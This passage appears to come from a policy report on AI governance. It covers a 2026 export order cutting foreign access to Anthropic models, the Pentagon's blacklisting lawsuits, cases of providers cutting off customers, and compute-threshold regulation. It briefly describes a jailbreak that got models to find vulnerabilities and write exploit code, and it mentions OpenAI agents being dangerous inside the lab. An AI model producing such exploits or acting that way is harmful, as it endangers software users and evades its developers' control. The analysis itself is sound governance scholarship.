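The Bureau of Industry and Security can impose a license requirement by publishing a rule or by writing privately to a single company, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. Such letters take effect immediately, and the bureau had already used them to block chip sales to China. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler, the bureau's head, told Congress in July that no other department had reviewed the Anthropic letter and that the law did not require such a review. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary license applications.

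Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The 2018 export control act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The bureau's regulations also let it require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain a product.

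Neither ground fits the order neatly. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, yet the order covered Canadians as well as Russians. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice steps the act requires before officials designate an emerging technology.

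The order also depended on treating a conversation with a model as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, an American company that gives controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. On this theory, if a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle asked Fable 5 to fix a program, Anthropic would be exporting to Canada.

For that to be true, Anthropic would have to "release" technology when its models answer users. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that it does, because users never see the weights or source code. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. But programmers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable version, and the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that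 version as a deemed export.

Lawyers called the order new for two reasons. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving foreigners remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power. Still, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible. He suggested that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build a cyberweapon.

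Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, asking a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. It said it had built its platform on Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the government's powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. No ruling in the case has been reported, so it remains unclear whether the government may lawfully issue such an order again.

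### How dangerous the jailbreak was

The government said it worried that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. In his letter, Lutnick named that risk but gave no evidence for it. Rozenshtein summarizes a fuller account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, who said that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

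Anthropic replied the same night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If those results are right, the order could not have kept this ability from Chinese intelligence officers, who could have used a Chinese model.

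Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but others supported it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing center agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published a technical assessment that outsiders could use to check its claims.

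The case for restricting Mythos 5 was stronger, since it had fewer safeguards and Anthropic says it finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. Officials were also concerned that Anthropic had given it to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern fits the military intelligence rule much better than the Amazon report does, but it would have justified removing only that partner, not barring all foreigners.

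Anthropic accepted that governments should have this kind of power but objected to how the government had used it in this case. Its statement said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power days earlier, with protections against political favoritism.

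### The Pentagon's earlier blacklisting

Many people suspected the order was punishment because the administration had already tried to blacklist Anthropic. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or possibly invoke a law that would treat its services as essential and force it to provide them.

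Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. This came closer to threatening Anthropic's compute than anything in June did. Google and Amazon, its main compute suppliers, both sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Taken literally, the ban would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

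Hegseth used two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Their entire justification was a four-page memo, mostly written after the fact, and they had since conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose the wider boycott.

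The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, voting two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude, Anthropic's model family, from the Pentagon's supply chain. The majority held that a company can be a supply-chain risk whatever its motives, because the risk comes from "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warns that on this reading an openly negotiated contract term can count as sabotage. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for hostile acts carried out by deception.

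Lin's ruling remained in effect because it concerned the other law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree.

### Whether the June order was punishment

If Lin is right, the February actions are a clear case of capture, because officials punished a critic with a power meant to keep saboteurs out of military systems. But the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, so even this finding is contested.

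The evidence about June is weaker. Hegseth celebrated the order, writing of Anthropic's expulsion from the Pentagon that "every passing day proves why that was the right move." Rozenshtein also notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. But Lutnick issued the June order, and Hegseth's pleasure in it does not establish Lutnick's reasons. A week after the letter, Trump said he did not consider Anthropic a security threat and thought it had "behaved very responsibly," according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). The government also lifted the order once Anthropic had changed its safeguards, although the company kept its limits on military use.

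Amazon's role raises a different suspicion, that a private supplier used the government against a dependent customer. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm this and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call." Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money from the shutdown. The Amazon report and its role in prompting the order are well established, but the theories that Amazon wanted to harm Anthropic and that Lutnick wanted to punish it remain conjecture.

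### OpenAI's limited release

On June 26, the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested this limit, which OpenAI called a short-term step. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

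This weakens the theory that the government was interested only in Anthropic, but also shows how far one letter's effects can reach. On June 2, Trump had signed an executive order inviting labs to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before releasing them. The order expressly ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Six weeks later, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next lab cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process.

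A voluntary program that officials back with this threat is close to a license requirement, which Congress never voted for. Using export law to make American companies submit products for review before release looks like mission creep, even if such reviews are a good idea.

### What the government controlled

Lutnick's power came from legal authority over Anthropic, which hosted the models and decided who could log in. He did not seize a chip or disconnect a data center. The letter would have worked just as well if Anthropic had spread its computing over a thousand sites with a thousand owners. Anthropic's exclusive possession of the weights was enough of a chokepoint here, although R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls "can only function where physical chokepoints exist."

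Decentralists can still cite the order as support for a network without an operator, since Lutnick would have had nobody to send the letter to. Customers who had already downloaded the weights would also have kept access, but that protection comes from open weights and does not require decentralized training. It would also have applied even if the government was right, so if the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks said, the downloaded copies would have stayed dangerous.

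Supporters of oversight see the order as proof that a government can remove a frontier model from public use within hours. However, Anthropic's American employees could legally keep using both models, so the order would not have contained a system that was dangerous inside the lab, as OpenAI's agents were that summer. For several days, the order also left the strongest model with its developer and a list of users that one official had approved, which is the kind of exclusive access Davidson and colleagues warn about. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason to build their own AI.

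The order ended after private negotiations between Lutnick and Anthropic, in which most affected customers had no part. Neither a court nor Congress ended it, so its short life is poor evidence that institutions kept it in check. The courts did better against the Pentagon, since Lin blocked the designation within four weeks. But nine months after Hegseth's announcement, judges still disagreed about whether he could exclude the company, which supports the decentralist complaint that legal remedies are slow.

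People who want to divide power among institutions would replace private letters with a statute that sets criteria, requires evidence and allows an appeal. The statute would also have to prevent officials from bypassing it. The 2018 act already had a procedure for controlling emerging technologies, but Kessler's bureau imposed a worldwide restriction through a letter that, in his view, needed no other department's approval.

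## When cloud providers and AI labs refuse service

A cloud provider or AI lab can also decide on its own to cut off a customer, without an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. The customer may lose hosting (the servers that run its website or store its data), access to an AI model, or office software such as email. Some of these are much easier to replace than others.

| Customer | What it lost | Notice | Remedy | Time without service |
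|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parler, a social network (2021) | Amazon's web hosting | Less than two days | Lawsuit; the judge refused to restore service | About five weeks, until it found another host |
| Karim Khan, International Criminal Court prosecutor (2025) | Microsoft email | Disputed | Moved to a Swiss provider | No restoration reported |
| Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner (2025) | Microsoft email and Teams | None, according to Nayara | Lawsuit; Microsoft restored service | About eight days |
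| Unit 8200, Israeli military intelligence (2025) | Some Microsoft cloud storage and AI services | A public review lasting about six weeks | None announced | No restoration reported |
| Windsurf, a maker of coding software (2025) | Most direct access to Anthropic's Claude models | Less than five days | Bought access through other suppliers | About six weeks |
| Companies with majority Chinese ownership (2025) | Claude | None; the rule applied at once | None against the rule itself | Still in force |

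### Misuse and public pressure

Parler was popular with American conservatives and had about 15 million accounts. On January 9, 2021, three days after Trump supporters stormed the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would stop hosting the site the next night because Parler had no effective way to deal with posts inciting violence. Parler admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence, but it sued Amazon the morning after the site went offline.

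The case depended on two neighboring clauses in Parler's contract with Amazon, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). One gave a customer 30 days to correct a breach, but the other let Amazon suspend or end service immediately. Parler did not deny breaking Amazon's rules, so Judge Barbara Rothstein found that it would probably lose. Parler also could not rely on the constitutional right to free speech, which only restrains governments.

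Parler also accused Amazon of favoring its competitor Twitter. Rothstein called the evidence for this "dwindlingly slight", since Amazon did not yet host Twitter's main service, although it had signed a contract to do so a month earlier. The evidence that Amazon acted because of misuse is stronger. Public pressure probably affected the timing, because Amazon acted only after the riot, though it says it had complained to Parler for weeks.

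Rothstein ruled within ten days of the lawsuit, which is fast for a court. By then Parler had only a bare-bones page on a Russian-owned service, Rosenblatt (2021) reported in *Parler loses early legal battle*.

Public pressure played a clearer part in Microsoft's decision about Unit 8200. Microsoft's employees were already protesting its work for Israel when The Guardian reported in August 2025 that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The company opened a review, found evidence that supported parts of the report, and disabled certain storage and AI services used by Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had never looked at the ministry's data. A provider can therefore enforce some rules without reading what its customers store, but Microsoft acted only after journalists investigated.

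Labs also block individual users. In September 2026, Anthropic reported blocking people whose use of Claude was linked to possible bioweapons research, according to *Anthropic Blocks Users After Claude Is Linked to Potential Bioweapons Research* (Eastman, 2026). The same report described Iran-linked users who had used Claude for influence campaigns and surveillance. Few people would want a lab to keep serving such customers while a court decided the matter.

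### Sanctions

Trump sanctioned Khan in February 2025 over the court's investigations of American and Israeli officials. Americans who provide services to a sanctioned person risk up to 20 years in prison, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. Khan lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail.

Who disconnected Khan is still disputed. Microsoft (2025) said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process and had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. In February 2026 its executive Hugh Milward told British members of Parliament that the court had made the decision, because customers control their own users' accounts (Business and Trade Committee, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct that testimony, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US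 sanction evidence*. Even if the court did switch off the account, it may have had little choice, since its main software supplier faced prosecution for serving Khan.

The court then began replacing Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, open-source software from a company owned by the German state. According to *The Netherlands is bracing for potentially devastating US sanctions against the ICC* (Quell, 2026), the court had moved off Microsoft products by September 2026. *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (Azernews, 2026) reports instead that Microsoft ended the relationship, but its only source is a defense lawyer quoted by the Russian news agency TASS.

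The court could not rely on European suppliers either. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, dropped the court that September because it feared American sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026). The United States did not sanction the court as a whole until October 9 (Anderson, *US sanctions*, 2026), so the threat alone had been enough to make ProcoliX withdraw. The European Union has a "blocking statute" that can forbid European companies from obeying American sanctions, but Quell reports that it may not protect an international body.

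The EU sanctioned the refiner Nayara on July 18, 2025, because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of it. Four days later Microsoft, an American company, stopped serving Nayara's staff in India, where EU sanctions do not apply. Nayara told the Delhi High Court that it had paid for the services and that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of the EU rules. Microsoft restored the services by July 30, as the court was taking up the case. The quick reversal suggests, but does not prove, that the sanctions had not required the cutoff.

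### Commercial rivalry

In spring 2025 OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, whose programming tool relied heavily on Claude. In June Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had wanted to keep paying for full capacity. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to save it for long-term customers. The OpenAI deal collapsed in July, another startup bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored access within days. The compute shortage had not ended by then, so OpenAI's planned purchase was probably the main reason for the cutoff.

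Windsurf is the only customer discussed here that lost service mainly because of competition, and it had done nothing wrong. It survived because it could buy access to Claude from other companies and offer its users other models.

### Ownership and nationality

Anthropic had never offered Claude in China, but Chinese companies could use it through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it barred any company that is majority-owned, directly or indirectly, from a country it does not serve. It said that Chinese law can force such companies to share data with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to help China's military or to train competing models. Preventing the training of competing models serves Anthropic's own interests as well as security, but Anthropic also gave up paying customers, which a company concerned only with profit would have been less likely to do.

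Anthropic updated its policy in November 2026. Access to Claude still depends on both location and ownership, and connecting from a country Anthropic does not serve can trigger an identity check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. Some users said they lost their accounts after showing a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs.

From October 1, people in Russia also reported losing their accounts after Anthropic sent them letters citing suspicious signals of rule-breaking, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). One had paid $200 a month for more than a year. Later that month, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reported bans after users verified their identity with Russian documents. One of them lived in New Zealand, according to Tech Times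 UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, Anthropic excluded people for their citizenship even in countries where it offers its service, which is harder to justify than a rule about who controls a business.

Blocked users can appeal to Anthropic, but few succeed. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and granted 42,000 (about 11%), according to 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026). Many banned accounts may belong to spammers or fraudsters, so the low rate does not show that the other bans were wrong. But the 42,000 successful appeals show that Anthropic makes many mistakes in absolute terms, and users appealed only 3.5% of bans.

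### Selective access to Mythos

Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos models differs from these cases because most of the people excluded never had the service. They lost nothing they had built on, but those given access gained an advantage over them.

The policy began in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. Anthropic gave access to companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It chose partners mainly for their ability to use the model to protect systems that many people depend on. It wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had models of similar ability.

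There is a good safety case for this. A flaw in a widely used operating system threatens everyone who runs it, so giving its maker a head start protects people who will never use Mythos. Sharing the model this way also gives more than one company access to it, as Davidson and colleagues recommend for reducing the danger of exclusive access.

But excluded defenders have reason to complain. A hospital or small software company may face the same attackers as Apple with less money and fewer experts. Security leaders argued that restricted access puts defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. They were objecting to the government's June order, but their argument also applies to Anthropic's partner list. The list also favored companies that were already powerful. Three partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft,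 are among the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute.

A private company made all these choices. An independent body could instead publish the criteria and hear complaints from organizations that Anthropic turned down, without making the model available to everyone.

### A duty to serve everyone

In many countries, a telephone company must connect anyone who pays, even if it objects to what they say. A neutral-carrier duty would similarly require cloud providers, and perhaps AI labs, to serve every lawful customer on equal terms.

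Such a duty would have protected Windsurf with almost no loss of safety, since Anthropic never suggested that Windsurf was dangerous. But a lab that is short of chips cannot serve everyone, so the law would also need a rule for sharing scarce capacity.

The duty would be less useful against sanctions. A legislature could hardly make companies commit a crime, but it could forbid them to go further than the law requires, as Microsoft may have done with Nayara and ProcoliX may have done with the court. The duty would also restore the Chinese-owned companies' access to Claude unless a government banned them. If Anthropic is right about the risks, some of those companies might pass Anthropic's technology to China's military.

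A strict duty to serve would do the most harm where a dangerous customer has broken no law. Microsoft acted against Unit 8200 under its own policies, so such a duty might have kept the surveillance data online. Someone planning a biological attack may ask many of the same questions as a vaccine researcher, and a lab that had to wait for proof of a crime could act too late. Anthropic would have to offer Mythos either to everyone, including attackers, or to nobody, which would take away defenders' head start.

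Parler would be a borderline case because most of what its users wrote was legal, but some posts may not have been. Judge Rothstein rejected the idea that the public interest favored making Amazon host violent content, according to *Judge denies Parler’s request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services*.

Lawmakers could let suppliers refuse anyone who breaks their published rules. That would avoid most of the danger but lose most of the benefit, because Anthropic could publish a rule against customers owned by competitors. A better approach would let suppliers refuse dangerous customers but regulate how they do it. Suppliers would have to give reasons, allow customers time to move unless delay was dangerous, and accept an appeal to someone outside the company. They could not refuse a customer for being a competitor. These rules would have helped Windsurf, Nayara and perhaps the Russian users,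 while still allowing Amazon to suspend Parler.

Another option is to remove the motive for unfair refusals. Corrigan describes a 1956 settlement that required AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, to license more than 7,800 patents for free and kept it out of other industries. Follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%. Barring cloud companies from owning labs would work similarly.

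A neutral-carrier duty would also give governments more power, because officials and legislators would decide which customers suppliers could refuse. The Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic is a reason for caution about this, though people worried about private capture might accept it. Customers can get some protection by contract instead. Milward told Parliament that Microsoft was willing to defend government customers in American courts and that it offered a version of its cloud that can run disconnected for a time. Charlie Maynard, a member of the committee, doubted that such promises would hold if the American government gave Microsoft a direct order.

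### What decentralized compute would have changed

Decentralized compute would have been most useful to customers that lost hosting. Parler needed ordinary servers, and a network that nobody could order to drop it might have kept it online for much of those five weeks. Its users would still have had trouble installing the app, because Apple and Google had removed it from their stores. Unit 8200 could also have used a permissionless network, which would have had no operator to enforce a rule against mass surveillance. It probably did not need one, since the Guardian reported that the unit had already moved its data and planned to use Amazon's cloud.

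Windsurf and the Chinese-owned companies lost access to Anthropic's model, Claude. More chips would not have restored that access, because Anthropic alone decides who may run Claude. They needed another good model, either one from a competing lab or one they could download.

Khan and Nayara lost access to office software, which takes very little compute. They needed a different email provider, copies of their own files, and programs that no supplier could switch off remotely. OpenDesk gives the court more independence from suppliers than a decentralized AI network would, because the court can run the software on machines it controls.

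The court's position after October 2026 is harder, since sanctions can also scare off banks, insurers and hosting companies. A permissionless network might keep some machines available to the court, but American owners who knowingly served it could face prosecution. The court also holds evidence that could identify protected witnesses. It could store encrypted files on strangers' computers, but ordinary software has to decrypt a file before working on it, so the machine's owner might be able to read it.

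## Whether compute thresholds protect the largest developers

Most laws on frontier AI use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Critics suspect that these laws help the biggest labs by burdening their rivals. Defenders reply that a threshold exempts small developers by design. Each side could be right at different times, because a small developer that is exempt today may cross the threshold in a few years, when training costs less.

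### Reporting, safety frameworks and licensing

The lightest rules are reporting duties, which might require a developer to tell the government that it is training a very large model or that something has gone wrong. A heavier rule requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it will assess and reduce severe risks. Under true licensing, the developer needs approval before it can act. A company that breaks a reporting rule may be fined when its model is already in use, whereas a licensing authority can keep a model off the market by not answering the application.

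President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the government and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk." Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The developer does not need approval to release the model, although the Commission can later restrict or recall it.

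California's SB 53 mainly requires safety frameworks. Its full duties apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers that meet only the compute threshold publish a less detailed transparency report, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The law sets no specific safety standard and leaves developers to explain whether and how they assess risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, rather than California's 15 days. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published frameworks.

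Congress is considering stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only the MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the labs and require models to meet government safety standards. The FRONTIER Act would rely on outside verification organizations and set no binding federal standards.

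| Rule | Who it covers | Main duty | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | Training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP | Report training and test results | None |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Assess and reduce risks, report incidents | Restriction or recall |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with full duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework | None |
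| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP in the July version, with extra duties for larger companies | Publish a framework, accept outside checks | Emergency orders |
| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Frontier models | Meet government standards | Government may block release |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Advanced models | Get approval before release | No release without approval |

### The theory of regulatory capture

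In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation and usually get it in a form that benefits them. A company that could gain millions from a rule will spend heavily to obtain it, while customers who each lose a few dollars have little reason to organize against it. Established companies especially value rules that keep out new competitors. Stigler's evidence included the limits American states set on truck weights in the early 1930s. States tended to set higher limits where more farmers used trucks and lower limits where trucks competed more closely with railroads, even after he accounted for road quality.

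The theory has two parts when applied to AI. The first is that fixed legal and audit costs take up a larger share of a small company's budget.

The other is about expertise. Officials who want to know how to test a frontier model have to ask people who have built one. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required developers to base their frameworks partly on widely accepted industry practices, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the first such frameworks, so a newcomer would have to meet expectations that its competitors had helped set.

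Private auditors could also become dependent on the labs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes an OpenAI proposal that assumes a new industry of private assessors. With only about five frontier labs to assess, a government team could be faster and more independent. An assessor with five possible customers would lose a fifth of its market by offending one. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors evidently saw this danger, because their July version required an annual report to Congress on the assessors' independence.

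### A compliance cost for three developers

Suppose complying with a law costs $2 million per model, and three developers spend $5 million, $100 million and $1 billion on training. They rent H100 chips at $2 an hour and use them at 30% of peak speed. These are illustrative prices, not estimates of what any existing law costs.

| Training budget | Compute it buys | Compliance cost with no threshold | Compliance cost with a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold |
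|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 40% of budget | 0% |
| $100 million | 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2% | 2% |
| $1 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.2% | 0.2% |

A threshold exempts the smallest developer from costs that could otherwise put it out of business, so the simple version of the capture argument fails. The middle developer still pays 2%, ten times the largest developer's share, but that is unlikely to decide whether it survives.

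A growing company has more reason to worry. A training run of exactly 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $19 million at these prices, so crossing the threshold would add 11% to its cost just as the company was becoming a serious competitor. California's revenue test largely avoids this problem, since $2 million is only 0.4% of the $500 million in revenue at which the state's full duties begin.

Licensing could do more harm through delay than through fees. If approval took three months, a startup with enough money for six months would spend half of it waiting, while a large lab could keep operating on revenue from its existing models.

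### When training gets cheaper

If the price of compute halves every two years, a $5 million budget will buy 10²⁵ FLOP in just under four years. The small developer's compliance cost would then rise from nothing to 40% of its budget, even though its training spending had not increased. A 10²⁶ threshold would protect it for about ten and a half years.

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* explains why regulators cannot simply raise the threshold. Developers learn to get more from the same compute. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, and eighteen months after OpenAI released it, models with 8 billion matched it on important benchmarks. A regulator that keeps raising the threshold will protect small developers but may exempt models as capable as those it once thought dangerous enough to regulate.

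Which mistake is worse depends on which capabilities are dangerous. If only the newest ones are, because society has adapted to the older ones, the threshold should rise with the frontier. But instructions for making a virus are no safer when a model trained with less compute can produce them. If that is the danger, a fixed threshold that covers small developers would be working as intended, even though it also helped large ones.

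Legislators have tried several ways to keep thresholds current. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined a compute threshold with a training cost threshold of $100 million, so the models it covered would have changed automatically with the price of chips. A Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, asked the Commerce Secretary to recommend changes at least every two years. The July FRONTIER Act would have let officials raise its thresholds by rule. That power would help officials exempt small companies, but a favored lab could also lobby them for a threshold just above its own size.

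Another approach is to regulate large companies rather than large models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls models a poor target because powerful AI systems now combine several of them with other software. The July FRONTIER Act partly followed this approach by adding duties in steps:

- Any developer above 10²⁶ FLOP would publish a transparency report for each new model and report serious incidents.
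- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a safety framework and annual audits.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also have to hire a government-licensed verification organization.

The higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a lab that had spent $5 billion of investors' money but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. This protects newcomers but reduces safety somewhat, since a model can be dangerous before it brings in any revenue.

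Compute thresholds would be hard to apply to decentralized training. No decentralized network is close to the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. If a permissionless network reached it, there might be no company with revenue to count and nobody to write a safety framework. Lawmakers would have to exempt the network, make each contributor responsible, or effectively ban it. Making each contributor responsible would burden small hardware owners more than any threshold does now.

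### Evidence from EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, offers some evidence about how regulation affects competition. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for advertising, analytics and similar services. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small ones, and market concentration rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect faded by the end of 2018 but lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

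Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found a larger effect on smartphone apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. They mostly compared the store before and after the law, so other changes to the store may explain part of the drop.

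The GDPR findings apply only partly to frontier AI. The GDPR covers companies of almost every size, while the American AI laws exempt small ones, so the findings show what can happen without a threshold but don't isolate the effect of having one. The GDPR also limits how companies use personal data, which is the main product in online advertising, whereas SB 53 mostly requires companies to produce documents.

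Customers could favor large developers even if the rule exempts small ones. Websites dropped small suppliers partly because large ones seemed safer to work with. A hospital choosing an AI model might similarly prefer a lab with an audited safety framework over an exempt startup that had none.

### What the labs have asked for

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. His testimony is the best evidence for the suspicion that OpenAI wanted regulation to keep out competitors. But that same month, OpenAI also said that companies and open-source projects below a high threshold should not need licenses or audits. In June, Time reported that the company had lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act.

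Two years later, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. OpenAI's lead had shrunk by then, so if licensing was a way to keep competitors out, the company had more reason to want it than before.

SB 1047 is a better test because it would have applied only to very expensive models. If thresholds protect the largest developers, those developers would be expected to support it, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and eventually said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was a newcomer, supported it. The opponents did not behave as though the threshold favored them, although they may have disliked the bill's penalties more than they valued any advantage over competitors.

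Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025 and, in a later policy proposal, supported exempting startups based on their revenue or research spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes many state AI laws and targeted Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act.

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. If so, Anthropic was seeking light regulation for itself rather than trying to burden its competitors.

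Labs also have mixed motives when they call for slower progress. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would prefer a slower pace. A slowdown would reduce their companies' sales, which suggests they are sincere, but it could also preserve their lead. If one lab's models are twice as capable as another's, and a rule lets each lab no more than double its capability every year, the second lab cannot catch up as long as the first keeps doubling. The SAFE AI Act would let regulators limit how fast capabilities grow, so it matters whether those limits apply to every frontier developer or only to the leaders.

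On the whole, the labs' record suggests that they want light, uniform rules that they help write. It offers less evidence that they want heavy rules to shut out small competitors. Light rules can still be a form of capture, since Stigler's theory concerns regulation that serves an industry, which can gain from weak supervision as well as from barriers to entry.

### Approval without a law

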